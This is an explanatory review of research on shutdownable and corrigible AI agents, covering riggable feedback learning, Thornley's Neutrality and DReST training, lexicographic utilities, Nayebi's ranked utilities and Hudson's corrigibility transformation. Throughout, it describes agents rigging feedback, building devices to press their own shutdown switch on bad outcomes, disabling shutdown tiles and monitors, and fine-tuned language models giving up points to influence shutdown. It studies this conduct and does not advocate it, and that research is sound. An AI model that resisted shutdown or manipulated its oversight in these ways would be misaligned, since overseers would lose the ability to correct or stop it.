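Armstrong and colleagues trained simulated agents on a version of this problem. An agent on a small grid could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. It could first ask either parent, whose answer decided which career it had. Each move reduced its reward by 0.1. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the agent asked her before collecting the money, for a total of 9.5. Going straight to the money would have earned 9.9 if the agent had already counted as a banker, but it needed her answer for that.

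When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent asked neither of them. Without asking, it kept a utility function that was an even mixture of the two, under which the money was worth 5. It went straight to the money and scored 4.9 by that mixture, but −0.1 by the doctor utility function. The agent avoided correct feedback because it could predict what the feedback would be.

### What the theorems exclude

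Armstrong and colleagues prove that if a learning process is unriggable, then for any set of candidate utility functions, the agent's best plan is never certain to do worse than some other plan under every candidate. They also prove that if the process is riggable, one can always replace the candidates with others, without changing the structure of the learning, so that the agent's best plan is certain to do worse in this way.

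Unriggability doesn't rule out all manipulation. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets 1 point if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward, so that it gets the point if the other side wins. Each of the two utility functions still has a probability of 0.5, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the reward and then plays to lose.

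A further theorem shows that for every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, over a large enough set of possible environments, that leads to the same best plans. However, the uninfluenceable process may use utility functions that nobody intended. For the child whose parents answer independently, it assigns 1.5 times the banker's function minus 0.5 times the doctor's when both parents would say "banker". An agent with an unriggable process therefore behaves as if it were learning about fixed facts, but those facts need not be about what its overseer wants.

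A learning process can be uninfluenceable and have sensible candidates but still point to the wrong goal. Even if the agent with the drugs can't change what satisfies people, it would still be learning the wrong thing.

A designer can make any learning process uninfluenceable by fixing a default policy and asking what the agent would have learned by following it. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to telling an agent to maximise whatever people would have written in an envelope if they had never turned the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but doing so gives it no evidence about what they would have written. On the grid, where the default was to visit the mother, an agent trained this way went straight to the stethoscope when she was certain to say "doctor".

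### Steering the goal and pumping outcomes

Rigging and the outcome pump both let an agent raise its score by manipulating feedback. Rigging changes which goal the feedback selects, as when the child asks the mother, whereas the outcome pump changes which outcomes coincide with a press. The agent builds the arm so that it can leave tails out of the average it uses to plan.

Preventing the agent from changing the probability of each goal would stop the child but not necessarily the pump, which can work even if the overall probability of a press stays the same. The chess example partly resembles both, because the agent changes its goal by changing which goal goes with which colour, without changing how likely either goal is.

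If switch presses depended only on facts the agent couldn't affect, it could neither build the arm nor rig the feedback. But an overseer needs to be able to press the switch because of something the agent has done. If people had never turned the agent on, they couldn't have written their reaction to its behaviour in the envelope. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process that people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, designers would have to decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent.

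## Doing without a single complete utility scale

The designs described so far put every outcome on one scale, so the agent can always compare an early shutdown with carrying on. Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between the two. Other researchers keep the comparison but rank oversight so far above the task that no amount of success can make up for disobedience.

### Preferences between trajectories of the same length

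In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). An agent that meets this condition has preferences between many pairs of trajectories that end in shutdown at the same time, but none between trajectories that end at different times. For example, a fact-finding agent would prefer five facts to three if shutdown came early in both cases, or late in both, but would have no preference between three facts with an early shutdown and five with a late one.

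Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it reliably picks X when offered both, and lacks a preference if it sometimes picks X and sometimes Y. An agent with a preferential gap, unlike an indifferent one, keeps choosing at random even after some improvements to one of the options. Its preferences are therefore incomplete, so Thornley's Second Theorem, which assumes complete preferences, doesn't apply to it.

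### How the agent comes to ignore the odds of shutdown

Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between lengths of time before shutdown need not resist shutdown half the time, because real actions rarely fix the length for certain. Early shutdown might be 1% likely if the agent resists and 99% likely if it doesn't, but every length remains possible either way. He calls such options "same-length lotteries" and argues that a competent agent will only choose between options like these. If the agent gave some length a probability of zero, no evidence could raise that probability, and the agent might bet everything it had against that length for no gain.

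The derivation then has three steps.

1. Together with three conditions that Thornley expects competent agents to meet (Negative Dominance, Acyclicity and Non-Arbitrariness), POST implies that the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries.
2. An agent that lacks a preference between several prospects won't pay to shift probability from one to another. In Thornley's example, an ice-cream shop spins a wheel to pick each customer's flavour. A customer with no preference between the flavours won't bribe the server to bias the wheel.
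3. The prospects that follow an early and a late shutdown are like the flavours, so the agent won't pay to make one length more likely than another.

Thornley calls the result Neutrality. Given two same-length lotteries, the agent reliably picks the first if it is at least as good as the second conditional on every length and better conditional on at least one.

Suppose a paperclip-making agent can allow or resist shutdown. If it allows shutdown, it makes 1 paperclip before an early shutdown or 3 before a late one, with a 0.1 probability of the late one. Resisting means making 1 fewer paperclip in either case, but raises the probability of a late shutdown to 0.9. The expected totals are 1.2 for allowing and 1.8 for resisting, so an agent that maximised paperclips would resist. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each shutdown time. It allows shutdown because that yields 1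 paperclip rather than 0 if shutdown is early, and 3 rather than 2 if it is late.

Neutrality doesn't settle cases where each option is better at a different length. For example, an agent might have to choose between earning $1 now and investing to earn $3 at the next step if it is still running. Thornley therefore derives a stronger rule, Neutrality+. He assumes that the agent satisfies the usual axioms of expected utility among lotteries of any single length, which gives it a utility function for each length. He also assumes Transitivity, and that swapping part of a lottery for something the agent likes equally well makes no difference, as long as the swap doesn't change the odds of each length.

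These utility functions still need a common unit. The trainers can supply one by making the agent indifferent between two coin tosses, one that pays $1 only in a short trajectory and one that pays $1 only in a long trajectory. They could also choose a different exchange rate. If w(l) is the resulting weight on length l, the agent picks the action a with the highest

Σ w(l) × E[U | length l ; a], summed over all possible lengths l.

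Thornley builds the weights into the utility functions, which is equivalent. With both weights at 1, taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. It behaves like an expected utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when shutdown comes, though its own beliefs about this may be accurate.

### The coin case

The weights in Neutrality+ don't depend on the action, but its expectations are conditional on the length. The rule therefore has the same structure as fixed-weight mixing, and the same fault.

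Let w be the weight on long trajectories, in which no press occurs, and 1 − w the weight on short ones. Suppose that something independent of the coin may also press the switch, so that both lengths are possible whatever the agent does. If heads is worth 10 in trajectories of either length, watching the toss scores 5w + 5(1 − w) = 5. With the arm in place, a long trajectory implies heads and a short one almost certainly means tails, so building the arm scores about 10w. (If the independent chance of a press is 1%, heads remains possible in short trajectories, which are then worth about 0.1 instead of 0.)

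The agent therefore builds the arm if w is above one half. If w is below one half, it prefers an arm that presses the switch on heads, which scores about 10(1 − w). It gains almost nothing from either arm only when the weights are nearly equal.

If the coin pays only in long trajectories, perhaps because an early shutdown comes before the payout, watching scores 5w and building the arm scores 10w, so the agent builds the arm for any positive w. Neutrality alone requires this when building the arm has no downside, since the arm is better conditional on a long trajectory and no worse conditional on a short one.

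Utility indifference corresponds to setting w to 1, so the outcome pump is usually weaker here. Suppose the agent can stake assets worth 100 on a one-in-a-million chance of 101 and arrange for the button to be pressed if it loses. If the assets count in trajectories of either length, gambling scores about 101w and keeping the assets scores 100, so the agent gambles only if w is above about 0.99. But if the assets are useful only in long trajectories, gambling scores about 101w and keeping them scores 100w, so the agent gambles whatever the value of w.

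Thornley concedes that his agents manage the news. In his example, an agent's prospects depend on a coin toss. If the coin lands one way, the agent will earn nothing more and will keep running for a third step. If it lands the other way, the agent could earn $3 at that step, but its overseers will shut it down first with probability 0.8. Beforehand, the agent can build a robot that resists the overseers and lowers this probability to 0.2. If shutdown comes early, the agent has $2 with or without the robot. If shutdown comes late, its average total is $2.50 without the robot and about $3.33 with it, so the agent builds the robot.

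Thornley gives four reasons not to worry much about this. First, the agent has to bind itself before it gets the news, because afterwards Neutrality stops it from paying to resist. Second, binding itself uses resources. If the robot costs $1, the agent is worse off at both lengths and doesn't build it. Third, when a robot is worth building, the agent uses the cheapest method, even if people can easily notice it. It would build an obvious robot for 50 cents rather than a hidden one for $1, even if this makes an immediate shutdown 99% likely. Fourth, the agent's most profitable commitment will often be to shut itself down after all but the very best news, which Thornley considers fairly benign.

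The argument about cost depends on the stakes. With equal weights, the agent would pay up to about 42 cents for the robot when $3 is at stake, and up to about $4.20 when $30 is. For a very large prize, it might pay for an expensive robot. The cheapest method is also not always the most visible. Thornley's replies make the pump less dangerous if the overseers are watching and can act in time, but they don't remove it from the decision rule.

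### Recklessness, power and unlikely survival

A neutral agent can also give up a great deal to gain a little. Suppose it can work for $1 or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it isn't shut down early. The chance of early shutdown is 1% if it works and 99% if it steals. Stealing earns $1 more whether or not the agent is shut down early, so it steals, although this lowers its expected earnings from $100 to $3. Thornley replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down, and they can then retrain it to dislike stealing. But this helps only if people can survive and repair the damage from the first reckless act.

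Staying on may also be evidence of the agent's abilities. In Thornley's modified paperclip example, an agent that resists and survives concludes that it is powerful and expects to make 10 paperclips instead of 2. Neutrality no longer determines the choice. Under Neutrality+ with equal weights, resisting scores 0 + 10 = 10 and allowing scores 1 + 3 = 4, so the agent resists.

Thornley expects such cases to be rare. Surviving after allowing shutdown is also good news, since it suggests that people are content to leave the agent running. Surviving after a weak attempt to resist is stronger evidence of power than surviving after a determined one, so the agent would put as little effort as possible into resisting. As the agent learned more about its own abilities, surviving would give it less new evidence of them.

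Rubi Hudson has raised a problem about tiny chances of surviving a shutdown command. Suppose the overseers have given the command and the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of continuing to run. With equal weights, it cares as much about that case as about the other 999,999 combined. Given a choice between $1 for finishing its work tidily and $3 if it survives, it chooses the $3. Thornley can reply that the agent won't give anything up to make its survival more likely, and that his trainers can choose weights that make it prepare for an early shutdown. But the weights don't change when the command is given. And since Thornley's argument requires every length to have a nonzero probability, he can't rule the case out by assuming that shutdown commands always work.

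A neutral agent might also build successors that aren't neutral. Thornley points out that the agent can easily copy itself, and that the copies would be neutral too, whereas building a capable agent without this trait would probably require training it. A reply in the online discussion of the experiments concedes that POST alone doesn't guarantee safe successors. If building a disobedient helper looked good enough at every trajectory length, the agent would build one, though it wouldn't spend resources to hide the helper.

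### Money pumps and hidden preferences

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off than when it started. An agent with incomplete preferences can seem vulnerable to one. It might swap three early facts for five late ones, since it has no preference between them, and then swap those for two early facts, ending up with one fewer early fact than it started with. It can protect itself by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down, so it would refuse the second swap. Its choices would then depend on its history, but this would not be hard for an agent with a memory.

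The same pump can't start between same-length lotteries, because the agent's preferences over those are complete. But neutral agents also violate Independence. Under this axiom of expected utility theory, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, shouldn't reverse the agent's preference between them. Thornley shows that a neutral agent may prefer to commit to Y if a coin lands tails, and then prefer X once it has. An agent that didn't look ahead might pay for the commitment and then pay again to escape it. An agent that did would have a reason to make the commitment permanent or to rewrite its preferences.

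Thornley acknowledges that such a rewrite could make the agent resist shutdown. He replies, as he does about managing the news, that the change would take a lot of resources, be difficult and probably be easy to notice. That is plausible for an agent that can barely alter its own code, but much less reassuring for the agents in Everitt and colleagues' model, which can rewrite themselves at every step.

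Another objection is that the incompleteness disappears after training. If a competent agent only ever faces same-length lotteries, and its preferences over those are complete, then none of its behaviour will reveal a gap. An ordinary maximiser would also face only same-length lotteries, so its behaviour would be equally consistent with having no preferences between lotteries of different lengths. Thornley accepts that the gaps play only an "indirect role" in deployment. Trainers create them with choices between fixed lengths, and the gaps are supposed to make the agent ignore the odds of each length later. This relies on the principle behind the ice-cream example, that an agent without preferences between prospects won't give anything up to shift probability among them. Experiments are needed to test whether a trained agent follows this principle.

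### Training agents to choose lengths at random

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training method called DReST, for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories". The agent faces the same situation many times in a row. Each time, its reward depends on how close it came to the best possible score for the trajectory length it chose, and shrinks the more often it has already chosen that length. The agent earns the most reward by choosing each length equally often and scoring as high as it can at each.

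The first experiments used small grids and simple agents. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks to collect coins on grids where pressing a button delayed shutdown, then tested them on new grids. Agents trained with an ordinary reward always chose the same run length in a given grid. On a scale from 0 (always the same length) to 1 (an even split between lengths), the DReST agents scored about 0.75 or 0.77, depending on the learning algorithm. They collected 74% of the coin value available at the length they chose, compared with 67% and 64% for the ordinary agents. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from fitting their training grids too closely.

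The same researchers fine-tuned four language models on 2,048 written scenarios. In a typical scenario, the model chose when it would be shut down and whether to hand in the stronger or weaker of two pieces of work. On 500 scenarios about unfamiliar kinds of task, the DReST models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for randomness, while models with ordinary fine-tuning scored at most 0.06. Both groups almost always handed in the stronger work.

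A harder test checked whether the models would also stop giving up points to influence shutdown, which the training scenarios had not covered. In one example, a model writing a legal brief has a 35% chance of a late shutdown. It can raise this to 75% by writing a script, but the time this takes lowers its score from 3 to 1 if shutdown comes early and from 9 to 7 if it comes late. Writing the script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so a maximiser writes it and a neutral agent doesn't. In a follow-up test, influencing shutdown raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points. The table gives the share of answers that gave up points to influence shutdown.

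| Model | Main test, ordinary fine-tuning | Main test, DReST | Small-gain test, ordinary fine-tuning | Small-gain test, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

DReST lowered the share of answers in which each model gave something up to influence shutdown, though a neutral agent would never do so. On the main test, all four models still did it about two-thirds of the time or more. The drop doesn't look like mere noise. When influencing shutdown improved the work at one length without harming it at the other, the DReST models still influenced it in at least 94% of answers. Noise alone would also push the rates towards 50%, but two of the models fell below 50% on the small-gain test.

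The evidence is still thin. The researchers added the small-gain test after noticing that the effect was largest when there was little to gain. They also had to rerun their language-model experiments after finding that option order had partly driven some earlier results. The models were answering questions about imaginary shutdowns, and none of the tests let them link shutdown to good or bad luck, the case in which Neutrality itself fails.

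### Thorstad's charge of lost performance

Thorstad thinks this kind of safety requires giving up too much. He compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail for tax evasion, they will be better off if they don't pay their taxes. That person overlooks how paying reduces the chance of jail. Similarly, a neutral agent does its best at each length while ignoring how its actions affect the length.

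In his example, an agent on a grid has two steps and can get three more by pressing a button. An ordinary agent presses the button to collect more coins, whereas a fully neutral one presses it half the time. If the short route is worth 1 coin and the long one 100, the neutral agent averages 50.5. It still gets the maximum usefulness score, because the researchers measure usefulness relative to the length chosen. The more coins the long route offers, the more the neutral agent misses, without limit.

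Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins would be closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness. But to do well by that measure, an agent would have to reliably prefer the longer trajectory, which is the preference the researchers are trying to remove. Thornley answers a comparison between a neutral agent and a car owner who refuses to pay for protection and returns to a smashed windscreen. The owner's reasoning fails because the owner would rather pay and keep the windscreen intact than save the money and have it smashed. A neutral agent has no corresponding preference for a longer trajectory, so it is consistent, but Thorstad complains that its users would want it to have that preference.

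Thornley's better reply is that the loss should be smaller outside such grids. When no action fixes the trajectory's length for certain, a neutral agent doesn't choose lengths at random, and it can still make long-term investments. It can also avoid accidents, because only a shutdown signal counts as the end of a trajectory. A litter-collecting robot that expects a shutdown signal at step 5 will wait for traffic to pass, which is worth 3 points to it, instead of crossing at once for an even chance of 4 points or none. But a neutral agent won't spend anything to keep people from switching it off, even by mistake. It may also steal $2 even if that means giving up a likely $100. Cullen and colleagues haven't yet measured how large these losses are in practice. Whether they are worth accepting also depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without this neutrality, and Thorstad thinks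 nobody has shown that they would do so when it mattered most.

### Putting the shutdown command first

A second way to depart from ordinary expected utility is to keep the agent's preference for obeying but make it outweigh everything else. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that a safe assistant needs all three features in the title.

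Their case for uncertainty builds on the off-switch game, which they model as a person sending an assistant information about the person's preferences and the assistant learning from it. As in the original game, the assistant always stays under the supervision of a fully rational person. If the person makes mistakes, the assistant stays under supervision only if it represents its own uncertainty about what the person wants, instead of relying on a single best guess.

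Benavoli and colleagues argue for allowing incomplete preferences in the person, whereas Thornley argues for them in the agent. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer, without letting them say that the answers can't be compared. Someone forced to choose may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. The assistant then infers that the person is less rational than they are, so it has less reason to defer to them. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that assistants have to allow for incomparable options.

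The third feature concerns the shutdown command. If an agent adds a fixed value for shutting down to the value of its task, the same difficulty arises as with the fixed payoff c. Benavoli and colleagues first make the value depend on the command, so that shutting down is good if the person has asked for it and bad if they have asked the agent to stay on. A valuable enough task could still outweigh any finite value. If ignoring a command loses the agent 10,000 points, it will ignore the command for a task worth 20,000.

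They therefore give up the Archimedean property, under which no value is infinitely larger than another. The agent compares its options first by whether they respect the command and considers the task only to break ties, so no finite reward can lead it to disobey. This is a lexicographic ordering, like the order of words in a dictionary, where a later letter matters only if all the earlier ones match.

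Such an agent has no reason to build the arm in the coin case. It weighs heads and tails by their true probabilities, so if shutdown is worth as much to the task as tails, building the arm scores 5 and so does watching. But if the priority covers only commands already given, the agent is still free to hide anything that might prompt a new command.

Strict priority also has trouble with small probabilities. If one plan makes disobedience less likely than another by even one in a billion, the agent chooses the first, however little it achieves. Exact ties are rare in an uncertain world, so the agent may never consider its task. Soares and colleagues' worry about an agent that endlessly checks its ability to shut down applies fully here.

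### Five ranked utilities

Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks more than the command. His agent has five utility functions, in descending order of weight:

1. Deference rewards the agent for waiting for approval, and penalises it for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. Switch access penalises any change in how likely the switch is to work.
3. Truthfulness penalises false messages.
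4. Low impact penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals.
5. The task comes last, and its utility lies between fixed limits.

Formally, the combination that Nayebi calls lexicographic is a weighted sum, so it is still a single utility function with complete preferences. Finite weights are enough because every term is bounded. Suppose the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and task utility runs from −1 to 1. Acting without approval changes the deference term from 1 to −1, which lowers the agent's utility by 20 points. The agent could gain at most 19 points in return (12 from truthfulness, 5 from low impact and 2 from the task), so it waits for approval.

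Nayebi proves that in a one-round game with large enough gaps between the weights, the agent always waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and minimises its impact, and otherwise pursues its task. This holds even when the person and the agent have different information. In Garber and colleagues' example of the file-deleting code, an agent that always asked without explaining itself scored only 1, while the best plan scored 7/4. Nayebi's agent can send messages, and if it truthfully reports which version its code was written for, the overseer can approve only the two good combinations. The plan is then worth (3 + 5) / 4 = 2.

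The first utility function largely builds in the behaviour it is meant to produce. The agent waits because waiting earns reward, whatever it believes about its overseer's judgement, so it would also wait if its overseer were the toddler in the self-driving car. Nayebi shows that an agent can meet his conditions for corrigibility and still do harm on average. To prove that his agent benefits people, he assumes, as *Human Control* does, that the overseer is vigilant and that an immediate shutdown does no harm on average. The low-impact term can also penalise the agent for getting people to change its values, which may discourage it from reporting a fault in them that the overseer would want to hear about.

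Real agents would learn these functions imperfectly. For the one-round game, Nayebi proves that the probability of a violation is at most proportional to the combined errors in the agent's utility function and planning. The proof assumes a limit on the largest error across all possible histories. Training can keep the average error small on familiar cases, but that doesn't guarantee a small error in a situation the agent has never met. Nayebi also extends the bounds to games with many rounds, including those in which agents build successors.

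None of this protects an agent that somebody has tampered with. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent modified by an attacker will ever violate corrigibility. The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose an agent behaves well while it runs another program in the background, but disables its switch if that program ever stops. A procedure that could always tell whether such an agent would misbehave could also solve the halting problem.

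The result covers arbitrary agents over an unlimited future, so an overseer may still be able to verify a particular agent built with checking in mind. Nayebi also shows that, over a fixed number of steps, a randomised procedure can certify safety in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The agent's owner could then use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show an outsider that the agent passed, without revealing how it works. But the certificate covers only the steps it checks, so an agent could pass even if it had already made a commitment that takes effect later.

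## Scoring actions as if updates were refused

A designer can also keep the agent's original goal and change only which future the agent assumes when it scores its actions. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) lets the agent refuse any change to its goal (an "update") without penalty, then scores every action as if the agent had refused. A small bonus for accepting updates makes the agent accept them anyway. Hudson treats shutdown as an update that gives the agent the goal of switching itself off at once.

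Pressing the switch is therefore a request that the agent could refuse. In *defining corrigible and useful goals*, an online post about the same idea, Hudson compares the switch to a button marked "Please Shut Down".

### Building the new score

A goal G here consists of a reward function R and a discount γ. The original goal serves as U_N. Q_G(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent expects under G if it takes action a in state s and then pursues G as well as it can. The construction has four steps.

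1. Score each action by Q_G(s, a), and make the agent care only about its score for the present step. This alone doesn't change which actions are best. An agent that resisted updates still does, because Q_G(s, a) is lower when an update is likely to stop it pursuing G.
2. Split every action a into two versions. In a_0 the agent refuses any update that arrives during the action, and in a_1 it accepts. Refusing is free, so the agent no longer gains by paying to block updates.
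3. Give a_1 the same score as a_0, which makes the agent indifferent between accepting and refusing.
4. Add a small bonus, δ, to the score of a_1, so that the agent prefers to accept.

The resulting score is

R_C = Q_G(s, a_0) + δ × 1[accept],

where 1[accept] is 1 if the agent accepts updates and 0 if it refuses them. Sometimes an update would help the agent pursue G, perhaps by giving it new abilities. Hudson then replaces Q_G(s, a_0) with the higher of Q_G(s, a_0) and Q_G(s, a_1).

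The agent gets δ for accepting even if no update arrives, so the bonus gives it no reason to provoke one. Scoring only the present step matters too, because if the agent added up its scores over time, a shutdown would cut off all the later ones and so give the agent a reason to stay on.

### A detour that disables the switch

In Hudson's first experiment, an agent on a grid gets a reward of 32 for reaching a goal square, with γ at 0.95. On the way it crosses a tile that sends a shutdown request with probability 0.9. It can disable the tile by detouring to a button first.

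Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps, the detour takes 14, and each route counts as a single action. The reward is then worth 32 × 0.95⁹ (about 20.2) by the direct route and 32 × 0.95¹³ (about 16.4) by the detour. Hudson set δ to 8.

| Route and response | Value under the original goal | Score R_C |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, refuse | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| Direct, accept | 2.0 | 28.2 |
| Detour, refuse | 16.4 | 16.4 |
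| Detour, accept | 16.4 | 24.4 |

An agent with the original goal and no way to refuse takes the detour, because the detour's value of 16.4 exceeds the direct route's 2.0. If it can refuse, it goes straight to the goal and ignores the request. The transformed agent also takes the direct route, but it accepts the request and usually shuts down before reaching the goal. Any positive δ gives the same result in theory, because the agent gets the bonus on either route. The fixed payoff c had to be set much more carefully.

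### What the theorem proves

Hudson calls a goal "basic" if its rewards don't depend on which goal the agent has. Making paperclips is a basic goal, but a goal that rewards the agent for every step at which its goal stays the same is not. Only basic goals can become corrigible in Hudson's sense, though the transformation also removes an agent's instrumental reasons for resisting updates when its goal isn't basic.

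A goal is "corrigible" in this sense if making updates ineffective, in any set of states, would leave the agent's best actions unchanged in every state. The agent therefore never picks an action in order to avoid an update or cause one. The definition covers only updates made through channels the designers have chosen, so the agent may still resist others, such as a hacker's attempt to change its goal.

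The transformation turns every basic goal into a corrigible one (Theorem 3.1). The proof is that R_C depends on what would happen if the agent refused updates, and a refused update has no effect on the agent's goal. Making updates ineffective therefore changes none of the scores.

The theorem also states that, until the first request arrives, the transformed agent does as well by the original goal as an agent that pursues that goal directly. This part assumes that, apart from the possibility of an update, the agent's goal does not affect what happens after it acts. The assumption would fail if people trusted only corrigible agents, but Hudson expects such reactions to favour the transformed goal. Holtman's example of a cat that bribes the agent to change its utility function shows that reactions can also work against the transformed goal.

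The 2026 revision of *Corrigibility Transformation* adds that no other corrigible goal leads to better performance, and that the transformed goal gives the agent no reason to avoid an override in the middle of an action.

### Why tails still counts

In the coin case, watching the toss scores 5 + δ. If the agent builds the arm, tails leads to a press, but the choice is scored as if the agent refused the update and was still left with tails. Building the arm therefore also scores 5 + δ, minus the utility lost in building it. If that loss is 0.1, the agent just watches.

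Utility indifference conditions on there being no press, which excludes every case in which the arm acts and leaves only those where the coin lands heads. Hudson's score keeps the excluded cases and removes only the effect of the press on the agent's goal. The agent decides whether to refuse when it picks its action, before the coin lands, so refusing is not evidence that the coin will land heads.

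The agent also can't use a vigilant overseer as an outcome pump, because the agent's score still includes any disaster that would have led the overseer to press the switch.

Hudson also points out that refusing is a real option, so the agent doesn't have to imagine how it might survive a shutdown that almost never fails. Conditioning on survival can make an agent's plans depend on bizarre and very unlikely events. Hudson raises a similar objection to Thornley's neutral agents.

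The agent can still lose money through bets about its own shutdown, as it could with Fallenstein's unreliable wire. It scores such a bet as if it would refuse the update, so it will bet everything it owns that it will still be running after the button is pressed. This also gives it a reason to cause the press, so that it can win the prize. Once the button is pressed, it accepts the update and loses everything. Its goal still counts as corrigible because it wants the press for the prize, not for the update.

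### Experiments on grids

The grid in the first experiment had a second tile that sent shutdown signals through a channel the designers had not approved. The agent was supposed to disable that tile, leave the approved one working and accept any request from it. Hudson compared the transformation with ordinary training, with rewards of 2 or 128 for shutting down on request, and with a version that couldn't refuse. Each method had 64 training runs. The table shows what the agents did about the approved tile when both tiles were working at the start.

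| Training method | Accepted shutdown | Refused shutdown | Disabled the approved tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation | 89.1% | 0% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary | 6.3% | 78.1% | 10.9% |
| Reward of 2 for shutting down | 6.3% | 78.1% | 10.9% |
| Reward of 128 for shutting down | 9.4% | 75.0% | 10.9% |
| No way to refuse | 0% | 0% | 62.5% |

The approved tile sent a request only 90% of the time, so the transformed agents accepted nearly every request they could have received. When Hudson switched that tile off, these agents reached the goal in every run. Removing the option to refuse made agents much more likely to disable the tile, as expected from the worked example.

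The second experiment tested changes of goal. An agent earned a point for every fruit it picked, but picking an unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered a request to switch to a policy that picks only ripe fruit. With fruit on 40% of the tiles, transformed agents accepted an update in 98.2% of tests, compared with 5.0% for ordinary agents. Agents that couldn't refuse learned to avoid the supervised fruit, picking 0.53 on average, compared with 8.04 for ordinary agents.

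When fruit was plentiful, a large reward for accepting updates worked almost as well as the transformation. But with fruit on only 20% of the tiles, agents trained with this reward accepted an update in 74.4% of tests, compared with 95.0% for transformed agents. In theory, such a reward should also lead agents to seek out updates. In the first experiment, Hudson didn't see agents step back onto the tile to get another request, but in the second, they often passed up a ripe fruit next to them to look for a supervised one.

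In a separate test on language models, a prompt describing the transformed goal almost eliminated attempts to disable a monitor.

### Blocking must cost something, and refusing must not

The transformation makes the agent unwilling to give up anything to block an update. As with utility indifference, the agent may still block one if doing so requires no sacrifice or is useful for some other reason. For example, it may press the button that disables the tile if the button lies on the shortest route.

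Hudson therefore wants designers to make interference difficult, and suggests a network of signals, including several shutdown buttons, spoken code phrases and a dead man's switch that triggers a shutdown if anything disrupts the other channels. An agent would then have to defeat many safeguards at once, although doing so could still be worthwhile.

Refusing must also carry no penalty in the future used for scoring. Suppose people who saw the agent ignore a request would cut its power half the time. The direct route would then be worth only 20.2 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.5), or about 11.1, so the agent would take the detour to avoid the request. Taylor's worry about people who use bombs when a button won't go down also applies here. Hudson's partial answer is that the agent may expect people to try the approved channels first, but in the future used for scoring, they have already tried them.

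The switch might also get in the way of the agent's other plans. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), Holtman describes an agent that plans in an imagined world where its stop button doesn't stop it. Such an agent might predict that threatening people would work better if it first kept them away from the button. Holtman advises overseers to watch for this and press the button before the agent can block it. If the agent predicts that they would always press it in time, it has no reason to try to block it. A transformed agent could have the same reason to guard its switch and still have a corrigible goal by Hudson's definition.

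### Accurate predictions

Errors in the estimate of Q_G(s, a_0) don't affect whether the agent accepts updates, because the same estimate appears in both scores and accepting always scores δ higher. But errors can affect whether the agent blocks requests in the first place. If the agent on the grid believes that refusals fail with probability f, it values the direct route at 20.2 × (1 − 0.9f), before the bonus, so it takes the detour if f is above about 0.21. If the detour added only one step, the threshold would be about 0.06.

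Hudson suggests calculating the score conditional on the refusal succeeding. Since refusals should nearly always succeed, this shouldn't require the agent to plan for bizarre events. However, it would bring back the outcome pump if the agent could influence when refusals fail. In the coin case, the agent could build the arm along with a device that makes refusals fail on tails. A successful refusal would then imply heads, and the plan would score 10 + δ.

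The agent also needs some experience of refusing updates to predict what happens after a refusal. Hudson conjectures that the rate of real refusals could fall to zero over time, and suggests making each refusal independent of the last, so that repeated requests are likely to succeed. A commenter on the post objected that the early stages of this training would be safe only in a simulation. Hudson replied that a pretrained model would need less of this training, and that the problem isn't specific to this method.

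Until training has worked, the option to refuse gives the agent an easy way to resist. Ordinary agents in the first experiment used it in most runs.

Another difficulty is that nobody can check predictions about actions the agent doesn't take. A predictor might misreport what those actions would lead to, steering the agent towards actions with more predictable results. Hudson proposes training two predictors in a zero-sum contest, in which one gains exactly what the other loses. This rewards accuracy without rewarding either predictor for influencing which action the agent takes.

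### Scoring before the action takes effect

The agent must receive its score after choosing an action but before carrying it out. Otherwise, it could choose an action that corrupts its own predictions and so raises that action's score. R_C allows this timing because it doesn't depend on the action's actual outcome.

Hudson's Theorem 4.1 applies the same idea to an agent that has learned to value high scores from whatever goal it has. Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic chess agent rewrote its utility function because it valued scores in this way. If the agent gets its score before the rewrite takes effect, the new function can't raise that score.

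This doesn't help if the same mistake affects the predictions. If the chess agent's estimate of Q_G counted the rewards its rewritten self would report, the rewrite would still be worth 10, compared with 3 for playing well. The theorem doesn't rule out this error, but Hudson expects training to discourage it, because the agent learns to predict rewards under G while it has a different goal. Hudson also recommends switching between several goals during training.

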